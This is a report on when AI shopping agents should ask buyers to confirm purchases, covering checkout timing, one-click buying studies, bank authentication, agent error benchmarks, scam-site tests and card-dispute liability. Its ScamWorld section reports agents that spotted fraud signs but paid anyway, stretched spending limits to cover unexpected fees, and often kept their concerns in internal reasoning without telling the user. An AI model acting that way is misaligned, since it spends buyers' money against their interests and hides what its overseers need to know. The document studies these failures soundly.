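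The best figures for how long people take to read and decide come from Zhou and colleagues' experiment, described below. Participants spent an average of 32 seconds per task on confirmation, sometimes over several checks. In their simulations, the researchers assumed 10 seconds for one check of an image-editing task. The 30 seconds in the shoe example is therefore plausible, though a bit long for a single pair.

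There seems to be no public measurement of how long people take to notice a shopping agent's request. In a similar situation, the ticket seller Skiddle gives people on a waiting list 20 minutes to respond to a text or email alert and then 8 minutes to pay (*How long will I get to buy after I'm notified*). These limits reflect what one seller considers reasonable and don't show how many people miss the alert.

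| Part of the delay | Buyer watching | Buyer away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages between machines | Up to one extra call, or about 20 seconds per step on web pages | The same |
| Merchant's check of the order | At most 4 seconds with Stripe | The same |
| Bank authentication | Nothing to do, or roughly 10 to 40 seconds | Nothing to do, or a wait until the buyer returns |
| Noticing the request | Close to zero | Minutes to hours |
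| Reading and deciding | About 10 to 30 seconds | The same, once the buyer returns |

If the buyer is watching, confirmation should rarely add more than a minute and a half, most of it spent reading the order or dealing with the bank. If the buyer is away, a 20-minute wait for a reply is more than ten times as long as all the other steps combined. Faster servers would barely shorten the delay in either case.

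An agent that buys without asking may still have to wait for a person, because the bank can ask the buyer to verify their identity. The merchant can also require a review. The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability* gives high-value orders and first purchases as examples of when a merchant might do so.

### What can change before the buyer answers

Under UCP, a checkout session lasts six hours unless the merchant sets another limit. After that, its status becomes "canceled" and the agent has to start again. If an agent opens a session with the default limit and asks for approval at 11 p.m., and the buyer approves at 7 a.m., the session will have expired two hours earlier.

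The agent then needs a new checkout, and under AP2 it also needs a new approval, because the mandate contains the hash of one particular checkout. A buyer who was slow to see the first request may be just as slow to see the second. The agent can avoid this by retrieving the current order, or creating a new one, when the buyer opens the request, so that the price on the screen is only seconds old.

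Other expiry times matter less. An ACP payment token has a time limit, but in Adyen's sequence the token vault requests the token only after the shopper says "Pay now", so the wait uses none of that time. A platform that obtained the token before asking the shopper would risk the token expiring during the wait. In Shopify's *Checkout MCP*, the agent's access token lasts 60 minutes, but the agent can get another with its own credentials, without involving the buyer.

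Price and stock can change while the session is still valid. The merchant can hold the item for the buyer or check again just before payment. If the check finds only some of the units in stock, Adyen tells the agent to offer the smaller quantity. If the price has changed, the agent has to ask the buyer again.

However, these safeguards depend on the merchant's settings. Adyen offers merchants a final price and stock check before it charges the card, but the check is off by default. Without it, the buyer may pay before the merchant finds out that the shoes are sold out.

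Software companies also differ on what should happen if the check itself fails. Stripe declines the payment when a merchant's approval is late. But if its separate check of price and availability gets no reply within four seconds, the checkout continues with the information in the merchant's latest product feed, according to Stripe's *Handle out-of-stock and price failures*. commercetools also lets the checkout proceed after a technical failure by default, according to its *Checkout extensibility*, though merchants can choose otherwise. Going ahead saves good purchases when a server is slow, but it also lets through some orders the shop can't fill.

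Stripe advises merchants to keep "unavailable" results below 5 percent of purchase attempts. Some of these failures come from out-of-date product feeds, so a faster answer from the buyer wouldn't prevent them. Even so, the 2 percent lost-purchase rate in the shoe example looks low for goods that sell quickly.

### A concert ticket and a box of dishwasher tablets

Ticket sellers usually hold a ticket for a limited time while the buyer pays, and put it back on sale if the time runs out. The hold typically lasts 5 to 30 minutes, according to Wix, whose software runs ticket sales for event organisers. It lasts 5 minutes at the ticketing company KYD (Nimali, *What does the checkout timer do?*) and 10 minutes at Moshtix (*Why is there a time limit for checking out?*). For the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles, LA28 gives buyers 30 minutes from when they add the first ticket to their cart (*Once I add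 a ticket to my cart*). Ticketmaster adjusts the time to demand (*Why is there a time limit for checking out?*). A Ticketmaster buyer who runs out of time has to start again, and a popular event may have sold out by then.

Suppose an agent finds a ticket that is worth $50 more to the buyer than its price, and the event will sell out before the agent can try again. The buyer is away. Half of all buyers in this position answer within 10 minutes, half of the rest within the next 10, and so on. With the error rate, catch rate and confirmation cost from the shoe example, the full rule gives these results:

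| Length of the hold | Buyers who answer too late (f) | Loss above which asking is worthwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 71% | $852 |
| 10 minutes | 50% | $606 |
| 30 minutes | 12.5% | $161 |

If a wrong ticket would cost the buyer $120, the agent should buy without asking in all three cases. If the buyer is watching and f is only 2 percent, the break-even falls to about $36 and the agent should ask. The same order can therefore call for opposite decisions depending on whether the buyer has the phone in hand. (Limits that the buyer approves before the sale opens are another way out.)

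Confirming in time can be even harder for a limited release of shoes. Stripe mentions releases that sell out in minutes, and if the merchant doesn't hold stock during checkout, even a buyer who responds quickly could lose the shoes to another customer.

If the agent prepares a reorder of dishwasher tablets while a week's supply remains, the buyer can answer the next morning and lose nothing. The session may have expired, but the agent can create another, probably at the same price. With f at zero, the only drawback of asking is the 30 seconds of attention it takes, so asking is worthwhile if a wrong box would cost more than $12.50. A wrong box that cost $9 would not justify the question.

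### Several checks in one long task

An agent filling a basket from a long shopping list can ask for confirmation partway through as well as just before payment. *When Should Users Check?* treats deciding when to ask as a scheduling problem.

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use existing agents for five tasks, including filling an online basket with ingredients for pizza. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When something went wrong, participants mostly followed the same cycle. They *confirmed* whether the result looked right, *diagnosed* the problem by going through the agent's steps from the beginning, and *corrected* the first wrong step. The agent then had to *redo* that step and everything after it.

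The last part of the cycle, redoing steps, takes longer when the error comes early. Suppose a basket takes eight steps of 20 seconds each and the agent makes a mistake at step 2. If the only check is at the end, the agent must redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. With another check after step 3, it redoes only two steps, which takes 40 seconds. If the mistake comes at step 7, the agent redoes two steps with or without the earlier check. The earlier check then saves only some diagnosis time, because the buyer already knows that the first three steps were right.

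The model weighs these possibilities by their probability. Let T[i, j] be the expected time to finish the task when the person has verified everything up to step i and will next check at step j. Then

T[i, j] = confirm(j) + P(i, j) · B[j] + Σ F(m) · (diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + B[m − 1]),

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. P(i, j) is the probability that all the steps after i, up to and including j, are right. F(m) is the probability that the first error is at step m, which equals the chance that the steps between i and m are right multiplied by the chance that m is wrong. B[j] is the expected time to finish from step j with the best choice of later checks. The first term is the time for the check itself, the second covers the case where it finds no error, and the sum covers each place where the first error could be. A computer solves the equation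 backwards from the last step, where a check is compulsory.

The paper's example has five steps, with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, so the agent has about a 32 percent chance of making no errors. Confirming, diagnosing and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The calculation leaves out correction time because every error needs correcting under any schedule.

With these numbers, the equation gives an expected 9.7 units for a single check at the end and 9.0 for a check after every step. Checking after steps 2 and 5 takes 7.5, because it catches errors from the two least reliable steps before the agent builds on them. The paper's schedule also checks more often early on and has no check between the last two steps, but it includes a check after step 3 that the equation, as printed, doesn't seem to justify.

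The researchers then tested the model's schedules on 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised a simulated agent on three kinds of task, once with a single check at the end and once with intermediate checks. In the shopping task, the agent looked for the cheapest version of each item on a list and added it to the basket. Its mistake, copied from real agents, was failing to replace an out-of-stock item.

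| Task | Steps | Chance that each step is right | Average time with intermediate checks | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping basket | 8 | 87.5% | 225 seconds | 48 seconds (17.44%) |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 216 seconds | 17 seconds (7.46%) |
| *Overcooked*, a cooking video game | 16 | 93% | 265 seconds | 49 seconds (15.64%) |
| All tasks | | | 229 seconds | 36 seconds (13.54%) |

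Participants spent more time confirming in total, but each check took 38 percent less time because they had fewer steps to consider. Diagnosis time fell by 17 percent and redo time by 22 percent. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29 percent when the error came early and about 2 percent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 percent when it came late.

Of the 48 participants, 39 (81 percent) preferred the intermediate checks and 7 preferred one check at the end. One participant wanted frequent checks for tasks such as planning a trip but only a final check for groceries. Many participants thought the shopping task was trivial, although agents often failed at it.

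A single confirmation at the end of a long task can take more time than several earlier ones. How much time the earlier checks save is less certain, because six of each person's seven trials contained an error. At the shopping task's own success rate, an agent would finish all eight steps correctly about 34 percent of the time, and any extra checks would then be wasted. More accurate agents would need fewer checks. In the researchers' simulation of a 16-step task, the best schedule had checks at nearly every step when the agent got each step right 70 percent of the time or less, and only a final check when it got each step right 99 percent of the time.

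The model also counts only time. Execution made up 78 percent of the total, but a buyer who does something else while the agent works may not mind that part much. The model leaves out money, although a wrong flight may bring a rescheduling fee, while the agent can remove a wrong item from a basket for free. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work consider compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

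The participants were also sitting at the screen, so they noticed each request at once. If a buyer were away and took 20 minutes to notice one extra check, the delay would be far longer than the 48 seconds the check saved on the shopping task. An agent filling a long basket should therefore ask partway through only if the buyer is there to answer. Otherwise it should finish the basket and send one request.

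## Why one-click purchasing exists and what an added step costs

Buyers may give up on an order because finishing it is too much trouble, even when they are at the screen and the goods are still in stock. Online shops have worked to reduce this friction since the 1990s, but European law later added some back for security. Researchers and payment companies have measured the effect of both changes.

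### What Amazon's button removed

Amazon applied for a patent on single-click ordering on 12 September 1997. *Method and system for placing a purchase order via a communications network* (Hartman, Bezos and colleagues, 1999) describes how people usually bought online at the time. A buyer put an item in a shopping cart and told the site that the selection was complete. An order page then asked for a name, card number and address, or showed the details from the last order for checking. The buyer confirmed these and the shop placed the order. For a single book, this could take much more effort than choosing the book. Each order also sent a card number over the internet, where someone might intercept it.

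The patent replaces this with a different sequence:

1. The buyer gives the shop a name, card and address once, for example during an ordinary order.
2. The shop's server assigns the buyer's computer an identification number, which the browser stores in a small file called a cookie.
3. The browser sends this number whenever it requests a product page. The server recognises the customer and adds an order button to the page, with just enough detail to show whose account it is, such as the last five digits of the card and a nickname for the address ("at home").
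4. The buyer clicks the button. The server looks up the stored details and places the order.

One-click purchasing removes the cart, the typing and the final review. The patent's first claim covers an order sent "in response to only a single action being performed", without a shopping cart. In a later filing with a similar title, *Placing a Purchase Order via a Communications Network*, the single action completes the order "without requiring the client system to confirm the order".

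After the click, the server sends a page that confirms the order, and a buyer who clicked by accident can review and change it there. A summary page does the same for all open orders. However, Hartman and colleagues also describe a simpler version in which a message just replaces the button. Their patent gives 90 minutes as an example of how close together several one-click orders might have to be for the shop to combine them, mainly to save on shipping. This period is not a deadline for cancelling.

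The patent office granted the patent on 28 September 1999. Amazon sued the bookseller Barnes & Noble over a similar feature called Express Lane, and Apple licensed the patent in 2000. Other American shops had to keep the extra steps or pay Amazon until the patent expired in September 2017. *Fewer Clicks, More Purchases*, a working paper (Unal and Park, 2021), cites an estimate that the patent was worth $2.4 billion a year, but treats such figures as anecdotal because only Amazon knew what the button earned.

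### Spending after a shop removed the steps

Amazon's patent on one-click purchasing didn't apply in Asia, where a retailer of shoes, clothes and other goods introduced the feature on 1 January 2017. The retailer gave its records, on condition of anonymity, to Unal and Park, two researchers at Cornell University. In *Fewer Clicks, More Purchases* (2023), they used 35 months of data and found that customers who signed up went on to buy more often and to buy more items.

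Customers who started using one-click checkout increased their spending by an average of 28.5 percent over the next 15 months, according to *One-click checkout increases spending and engagement, shows study* (Lee, 2023), Cornell's account of the research. They ordered 43 percent more often and bought 36 percent more items. If these figures are directly comparable, the average order's value fell by about 10 percent, so the extra spending came entirely from more frequent orders. Perhaps customers stopped saving up items for one large order once they could order with one click.

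The 2021 working paper, which used 32 months of data and compared adopters with other customers, reports a smaller effect. Spending rose 17.4 percent over 12 months, with 5.1 percent more orders and 6.2 percent more items per order.

Customers chose whether to sign up, and those who already spent more were more likely to do so. The 977 adopters in the sample had spent $14.98 a month on the site in the year before they joined, compared with $6.21 for the 17,229 customers who never joined. Simply comparing the two groups' spending would therefore overstate the button's effect.

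To avoid this, Unal and Park used propensity score matching. They used past purchases, returns, website visits, age, region and other information to estimate how likely each customer was to sign up. They then paired adopters with non-adopters who had been about equally likely to sign up. This gave 801 pairs whose earlier spending was similar.

| Average online spending per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
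| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adopters | $11.61 | $17.32 | +$5.71 |
| Matched non-adopters | $11.17 | $12.50 | +$1.33 |

Adopters' monthly spending rose by $4.38 more than that of the customers they were matched with. Adjusting further for differences between customers lowered the estimate to $3.48, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly $0.20 to $6.75.

The $3.48 increase is 30 percent of what adopters spent before, well above 17.4 percent. The lower percentage comes from logarithms of monthly spending, which give large purchases less weight. The average customer ordered only about once every three months, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added $1 to every month's spending. The lower percentage depends partly on that choice, and the dollar figure is easier to interpret.

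Customers chose whether to join, so this is a quasi-experiment and can't rule out that some joined because they were about to buy more. Someone expecting a baby might sign up for one-click buying and then spend more for a year, with or without the button. Their earlier purchases wouldn't show this.

Some of the results fit that explanation. Spending rose 29.7 percent in the first three months, 23.4 percent over six and 17.4 percent over twelve. Unal and Park attribute the shrinking increase to novelty wearing off, but a temporary need for more goods would produce the same pattern. Adopters also used the button for only 51 percent of their later orders, so saved clicks can't directly explain the rest. Unal and Park suggest that an easier checkout made the whole site more attractive, since adopters visited it 18.5 percent more often, but people who already planned to buy more would also visit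 more often.

To test for self-selection, the researchers compared early adopters with people who joined a few months later. The three-month increase was 28.4 percent, close to the original estimate, which makes it less likely that adopters were just a different kind of customer. Timing could still explain the increase, because the later group had not yet reached whatever moment led them to join. The sample also left out anyone who switched the feature off before the study ended, including people who regretted using it.

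One-click buying probably increased spending at this shop, but the size of the effect is uncertain. If the estimated rise of 17.4 to 28.5 percent is accurate, the old checkout was losing the shop 15 to 22 percent of what these customers would otherwise have spent. By comparison, the shoe example assumed that a confirm step loses 2 percent of good orders.

### A step added by law

The European Union's rules on strong customer authentication require banks to check a payer's identity using two of three kinds of proof: something the payer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For online card payments, this check usually goes through 3D Secure. The requirement took full effect for cards at the end of 2020, with exemptions for some payments.

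In the first half of 2021, about 22 percent of card payments in web browsers and up to 53 percent of those in apps failed when the bank asked for this extra proof, according to card network figures cited by EMA (2022), an industry body for electronic-money companies. CMSPI, a payments consultancy, estimated a European failure rate of 29 percent for September 2021, up from 26 percent in August, according to The Paypers' *CMSPI releases SCA economic impact assessment for September 2021*. The rate was 44 percent in Belgium and 36 percent in Germany.

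The Paypers' *SCA for PSD2 could cost merchants more than EUR 100 bln* reports that 35 percent of payments through the newer version of 3D Secure failed in tests before the rules took full effect. Buyers abandoned 25 percent of payments, and another 10 percent failed because of refusals or technical errors. Without the check, abandonment was in single digits, so the added step seems to have driven away at least 16 buyers in every 100.

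Some payments would have failed anyway. The Paypers' *CMSPI releases SCA economic impact assessment August 2021 analysis* reports that wrongly refused online payments cost retailers an estimated €20 billion a year even before the rules. All these figures come from the payments industry and its advisers, and many of those companies had an interest in looser rules or in selling a remedy.

A more independent estimate comes from *Innovation in Customer Authentication Methods, Card-Based Internet Payments and User Experience* (Ardizzi, 2017), by an economist at the Bank of Italy. Ardizzi studied 58 banks and other card issuers in Italy from 2011 to 2016, before the European requirement. For each half-year, he compared the share of an issuer's online credit-card payments that used 3D Secure with the average amount its customers spent online per card. He compared each issuer with itself over time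 and controlled for market-wide changes.

When the share of payments using 3D Secure rose by one percentage point, online spending per card was about 0.3 percent lower. If that relationship held from no payments using 3D Secure to all of them using it, spending would be about 29 percent lower. The share did change a great deal within individual issuers over these years, but the issuers that adopted 3D Secure fastest may have differed from the others in ways the data didn't capture.

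Some of the missing spending may only have moved to other cards. In Italy, 3D Secure came to prepaid cards later than to credit cards. Ardizzi found that as an issuer's credit-card authentication increased, online spending on its prepaid cards rose too, although the result was statistically significant in only some of his tests. A buyer whose payment fails can also try again or go to a shop. CMSPI's estimate of €90 billion in yearly sales "at risk" is therefore probably much larger than the sales merchants lost.

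An added check doesn't always reduce sales. Ardizzi cites Adyen research in which 3D Secure raised the share of completed purchases in some countries and lowered it in others. He also cites a PayPal analysis in which customers abandoned 40 percent more payments after 3D Secure was introduced. He cautions that neither company published its methods in enough detail for others to assess them.

A confirmation step should lose fewer purchases than these identity checks if the buyer is at the screen. A willing buyer can fail an identity check because their phone is dead or a code never arrives, while approving an order may take only a tap. The two steps can also be combined, as in ChatGPT Wallet, where a face or fingerprint scan both approves the order and helps prove who the buyer is. If the bank accepts that scan as its own check, confirmation might add little more than the time it takes to read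 the order.

### Purchases that parents never approved

A checkout can also have too little friction. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought consumer-protection cases against Apple, Google and Amazon over purchases children made inside apps. Many of the apps were games where a child could buy virtual goods, such as coins, and the company charged the parent's card.

| Company | What was missing at the point of purchase | Refunds |
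| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple | The password box often didn't explain that the password would complete a purchase. It also opened a 15-minute period in which a child could buy more without a password. | At least $32.5 million, under a 2014 settlement |
| Google | At first, there was no password. A later password box didn't show the charge, and it opened a 30-minute period for further purchases. | At least $19 million, under a 2014 settlement |
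| Amazon | At first, there was no password. From 2012, Amazon required one for single charges above $20, which left smaller charges open. | More than $70 million in charges became eligible in 2017, after a court found Amazon liable |

The settlements with Apple and Google required them to get the account holder's express, informed consent before charging for items in apps. The refund amounts don't measure how common unwanted purchases were, because Apple's and Google's are negotiated minimums and Amazon's is the value of the charges eligible for refunds.

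Apple asked for a password before the first purchase, so a simple count of steps would have included a confirmation. However, a parent could type it without knowing that it would buy anything, and it then allowed 15 minutes of purchases that the parent hadn't seen. A shopping agent could have the same problem if it asked "Shall I go ahead?" without showing the order, or treated approval of a pair of shoes as permission to buy socks as well.

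The FTC's cases also resemble agent purchases because a child chose the goods and a parent paid for them, much as an agent chooses goods and charges them to its user's card. With one-click buying, the person who clicks Amazon's button is usually the person who pays.

### Whose loss a lost sale is

Merchants and buyers lose different amounts when a purchase fails. Suppose a shop would earn $30 on the running shoes, but the buyer gives up because approving the order would take 30 seconds. The shop loses $30. At the value of time used in the shoe example, those 30 seconds are worth 50 cents, so if the buyer made a considered choice, the shoes were worth less than 50 cents to them beyond their price.

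A buyer who wanted the shoes but never saw the request loses much more, the full $10 that the shoes were worth beyond their price. The lost-purchase rate (f) combines both kinds of buyer, so it can be a misleading measure of the confirm step's harm.

With f at 16 percent, as the authentication tests suggest, and a value of $10 for every lost order, the loss above which the agent should ask about the shoes rises from $17.25 to about $50. If all of those buyers gave up by choice and lost only 50 cents each, it falls to about $14. A high abandonment rate may therefore be a serious problem for the shop and make almost no difference to whether its customers benefit from confirmation. (People also give up on things they would have been glad to have, so the true figure for buyers is probably somewhere in between.)

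A buyer may be better off if a purchase fails. Unal and Park looked for signs of impulse buying and found that one-click customers returned 1.4 percent more products, while the proportion of purchases they returned rose by 0.8 percent. They took this as limited evidence that the feature caused impulse buying. But returns include only the regretted purchases that are worth the trouble of sending back. If a customer keeps a $12 T-shirt but never wears it, the shop records a successful sale. Unal and Park also cite a 2003 experiment in which people who paid in one step remembered their past spending less well than those who paid in several.

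The extra sales at the Asian retailer may also have come from rivals with slower checkouts, a suggestion Lee attributes to the researchers. Customers didn't buy less in the retailer's physical stores. If the suggestion is right, one-click buying was worth a lot to the retailer but mostly changed where its customers bought similar things.

In the early years of 3D Secure, merchants that used it no longer had to pay for fraudulent purchases, because liability moved to the bank that had issued the card. Ardizzi notes that merchants and banks nevertheless adopted it much more slowly than expected. Many merchants seem to have preferred the risk of fraud to the risk of losing a sale.

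### From one click to an agent's purchase

One-click buying saves work after a person has chosen a product. Someone buying a book, for example, has already found it and read its page, so the button only removes the typing and a second look at the order. But if someone asks an agent for black running shoes under $100 and it buys a pair in one step, the buyer may not see the shoes until they arrive. A confirmation step may be the buyer's only chance to decide on that particular pair.

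The one-click evidence is most useful when the buyer has already named the product. When someone tells an agent to reorder the same dishwasher tablets, asking them to confirm adds little except friction, as the old checkout did. But if they ask for "a present for my father", the agent's proposal is closer to a shop assistant's suggestion, which a customer would expect to see before paying. Because Unal and Park's customers picked the products themselves, the data can't show how many such suggestions people would reject, and the small rise in returns doesn't show how often agents choose badly.

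An agent's confirm step should also be easier than the checkout Amazon replaced, because the agent already has the address and a way to pay, so the buyer only has to read one screen and answer. An estimated 15 to 22 percent loss of spending is therefore probably too high for a buyer who is watching, although it could be too low for one who is away.

Completed sales are a poor measure of how many good orders an agent's confirm step loses, because a rejected mistake and an abandoned good order both appear as a missing sale. In the shoe example, asking for confirmation reduces completed purchases by about 6 in every 100. Four of those are wrong orders that the buyer rejected, and only about two are good orders lost to friction. A platform that counted only completed purchases would attribute all six to friction, and it might remove a confirm step that was mostly stopping wrong orders.

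## How often agents buy the wrong thing, what it costs and who pays

How many wrong orders a confirm step can stop depends on how often the agent proposes one. The shoe example assumed an error rate of 5 percent. Agents have done much worse in tests, although the tests were probably harder than most everyday shopping.

### Visa's test of 22 models

In November 2026 the card network Visa published the results of its Agentic Commerce Benchmark, which covered 22 models from 12 developers. Each model tried 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a laptop, three times, for a total of 990 attempts across all models.

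Customers in these tasks leave important needs unsaid. One customer wants a TV but mentions only a relative's brand recommendation and their own membership with an outside supplier. The model has to find out the budget, the video formats the TV must play and what the customer needs for gaming. It should then buy a TV that fits, or nothing if none does. It passes only if it uncovers every requirement before making the right decision.

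The models failed 42.8 percent of attempts, or about 424. In 54 percent of those failures, or about 229 attempts, the model bought something. So 23 percent of all attempts ended in a purchase that failed the test.

The error rate in the confirmation rule (p) is the share of proposed purchases that are wrong, so it has a different denominator. If all 566 successful attempts ended in a purchase, there were 795 purchases, and 29 percent of them failed the test. If a fifth of the successes were instead correct decisions not to buy, the share would rise to 34 percent.

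However, some purchases that failed the test may still have suited the customer. Visa's 54 percent combines products that didn't meet the customer's requirements with purchases the model made before it had uncovered all of them, and Visa's announcement doesn't separate the two. NDTV Profit's *Black Friday’s AI Paradox?* and Realtid both describe all of these purchases as products that didn't match the request, which probably overstates the result. If half of them suited the customer anyway, the 29 percent would fall to about 14 percent.

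Even a 14 percent error rate is nearly three times the rate in the shoe example. At 14 percent, the agent should ask whenever a mistake would cost more than about $6, down from $17.25. At 29 percent, that threshold falls to about $2.80. At either rate, the agent should ask even about the returnable shoes, where a mistake costs the buyer $15.

The best models passed 37 of their 45 attempts and the worst passed 13. If the best models' failures ended in a purchase as often as failures did on average, about 10 percent of their purchases failed the test. At that rate, the returnable shoes would still be worth confirming. The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2 percent of the time, compared with 44.4 percent for the five that uncovered the fewest, so many failures seem to start when a model hasn't asked about a requirement.

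A model's past success on a task only partly predicted its next attempt. In about 113 of the 330 combinations of model and task, the model passed all three attempts. In the rest, models passed about 35 percent of attempts, so the same model could buy the right TV on one attempt and the wrong one on the next.

Visa sells services for agent purchases, so it has a commercial interest in how people see the risks of those purchases. It hasn't tested checkout or payment yet, where further errors could arise.

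Another benchmark suggests that unstated requirements are the main difficulty. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), seven models recommended products in 662 tasks. Their average accuracy was 51.8 percent when the request left at most one requirement implicit, and 27.2 percent when it left three or more implicit. Adding explicit requirements had no such effect. Almost every model read the shopper's profile, which contained some of the missing information, but the models often failed to use what they had read.

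The error rate therefore probably varies a great deal between orders. An agent asked for "black running shoes, size 9, under $100" has little to infer, while one asked for "a present for my father" has to infer nearly everything. The rule depends on the share of real orders that agents get wrong, but no company seems to have published that figure for its agents.

### Fraudulent shops

An agent may also choose the right product from a shop that will never send it. For *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites from reported cases and ran them on local computers, where agents could "pay" without losing money. The sites included fake shops, rental listings and investment schemes in 26 languages. In one real case the researchers describe, a fake store of the supermarket chain ALDI appeared as a sponsored result in Google Search and offered a TV on wheels, which the real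 ALDI doesn't sell.

Each fraudulent site shows a sign of fraud before the agent can complete the harmful action, because an agent can't detect what the page doesn't show. About half of these sites had at least part of this sign on their original pages, and the researchers added it to the others. They also built 53 legitimate sites to check that agents weren't just refusing everything.

| Model | Completed the harmful action | Stopped and warned the user | Completed the task on legitimate sites |
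| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 100% |

The agents fell for the scam in 492 of 2,262 attempts, or 22 percent. They went ahead in 28 percent of scams that involved a payment but only 2 percent of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a digital wallet. About half of the sites fooled none of the models. The sites that were hardest to detect looked like ordinary shops or services and asked for an ordinary payment.

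In 220 of the 492 cases, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before it went ahead. For example, one agent questioned a $150 rental deposit to a private owner through Zelle, an American bank-transfer service, but still paid it. According to the site, the deposit wouldn't count toward the rent.

Agents that voiced a concern but still went ahead usually cited the user's request as their reason (317 of 354 cases, in a separate count). Some treated a spending limit as approval of unexpected fees. For example, an agent given a $100 limit for shoes might pay a $12 "release fee" because the total stayed under $100. Agents that stopped often said that the request did not authorise the site's terms (1,230 of 1,700 cases). On 105 tasks, different models raised the same main concern but made opposite decisions. Wu and colleagues caution that the agents' stated reasons may not be the real causes of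 what they did.

A confirm step seems well suited to such cases, since the agent has noticed something odd and the buyer can decide whether to accept it, provided the agent tells the buyer about the concern. In 164 of the 220 cases, the concern appeared in the model's internal reasoning but in none of its messages. A confirmation screen based on those messages would have shown the buyer the $150 deposit without the concern.

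The researchers also tested adding one sentence to the user's request, warning that some websites may be scams and telling the agent to check before paying or sharing details. Across the three models tested with it, the share of payment scams that succeeded fell from 34 to 2 percent. The agents also completed 3 percent fewer tasks on legitimate sites. That is close to the 2 percent of good orders lost to the confirm step in the shoe example, but the warning takes none of the buyer's attention. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible had almost no effect.

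The warning worked, which suggests that the models could already recognise most of the scams but didn't do so while shopping. When the researchers asked directly whether a site was legitimate, the models identified 97 percent of the scams, including 95 percent of the sites that had fooled them earlier. A platform could therefore run this check itself before interrupting the buyer.

All these rates apply to agents already on a scam site. How often agents reach one in ordinary shopping is unknown, and real scam sites may show no sign of fraud until after the payment.

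### The loss from different purchases

The loss (L) depends on how much the buyer can get back. The amounts below are illustrative, with the same catch rate (80 percent) and cost of asking (69 cents per order) as before.

| Wrong purchase | What the buyer gets back | Loss (L) | Error rate (p) | Loss that asking prevents per order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Returnable shoes, $100 | The price, less $15 in postage and trouble | $15 | 5% | $0.60 |
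| Final-sale shoes, $100 | $20 from selling them on | $80 | 5% | $3.20 |
| Non-refundable hotel room for the wrong night, $180 | Nothing, and the right night now costs $40 more | $220 | 5% | $8.80 |
| Shoes from a fake shop, $100 by bank transfer | Nothing | $100 | 0.14% | $0.11 |

A loss can exceed the purchase price, as with the hotel room. The fake shop's error rate is based on the assumption that 1 order in 200 leads the agent to such a shop and that the agent then pays 28 percent of the time, as in ScamWorld. At the resulting error rate, fraud alone would not justify asking a person to confirm a $100 purchase.

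However, a single confirmation can catch both kinds of error. For the returnable shoes, adding 11 cents for fraud to 60 cents for ordinary mistakes gives 71 cents, just above the cost of asking. If the buyer would notice only half of the fake shops, the total falls to 67 cents and asking is no longer worthwhile. The lower figure may be more realistic, since scammers design these shops to fool people.

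Some losses grow until the buyer notices them. One ScamWorld site sold an online course for a single payment, but the terms also enrolled the buyer in a $29-a-month membership. A buyer who noticed this after six months would have lost $174 on top of the course price.

An agent often can't tell how large the loss from a wrong purchase would be. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) examined whether merchants' websites give agents enough information to decide on a purchase. All four merchants it studied in depth left either the total price or a refund term unclear. It also assessed 330 merchants by a fixed rule, and only about one in three published enough for a ranked score. The full price was the term most often missing. A create call can supply that price, but the agent still has to find and understand the refund terms.

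When the refund terms are unclear, the agent should use the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. For the shoes, that average passes the $17.25 break-even once there is a 4 percent chance that the sale is final, so the agent should ask unless it is nearly certain that the buyer can return them.

For an extreme case, suppose an agent that arranges someone's public appearances can commit them to paying $30,000 for a conference speaking slot. The right slot is worth $1,000 more to them than the fee, and a wrong one is worth nothing. Reading the offer takes 20 minutes, or $20 of their time. With the same catch and lost-purchase rates as before, the agent should ask for confirmation unless fewer than 1 in 600 of its proposals are wrong. None of the agents in these tests had an error rate close to that low. If more than about 14 percent of proposals are wrong, one confirmation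 isn't enough, and the agent should leave the booking to the person.

### Card disputes when the agent had permission

The buyer's loss also depends on whether someone else has to pay for the mistake. At a panel in June 2026, Courtney Robinson of the financial-data company Akoya called liability for shopping agents one of many big unsolved questions, according to Fortune (2026).

American rules let cardholders challenge unauthorised charges and certain billing errors. But Bank of America, Capital One, ING and other banks warn that customers may have to pay if they allowed an agent to buy and it misunderstood them, according to the Utah broadcaster KSL. Kiplinger compares using an agent to giving another person your card, where the bank still regards a purchase as authorised if that person buys the wrong thing. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, told the magazine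 that banks hold customers responsible for what an AI does with their authorisation. Painter doesn't speak for a bank, and his company could gain from stricter checks, but his account fits the banks' warnings.

Visa plans to apply essentially the same dispute rules to agents' purchases as to any others. In AP's *Visa Plugs Its Payment Network Into ChatGPT*, Visa's product chief, Jack Forestell, describes two questions: whether the consumer intended to make the purchase, and whether the merchant processed it correctly. Three versions of the shoe order show where these questions work well.

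- A thief uses the card to buy shoes. The buyer never intended the purchase and has a strong claim.
- The agent orders size 9 and the shop sends size 8. The merchant made the mistake, so the buyer again has a strong claim.
- The agent orders size 8 by mistake and the shop sends size 8. The merchant did nothing wrong, and the buyer did intend to buy shoes, though not this pair.

Forestell acknowledges the third kind of case, where both sides acted properly but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem". He says Visa is changing its payment tokens and the data it collects to prevent such problems. These changes may reduce errors and provide better evidence, but they don't settle who pays for the errors that remain. Mastercard likewise tells developers that chargeback rights, which allow a card payment to be reversed through the bank, apply to agents' transactions. Buyers keep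 their existing protection against merchants but don't necessarily gain any against the agent.

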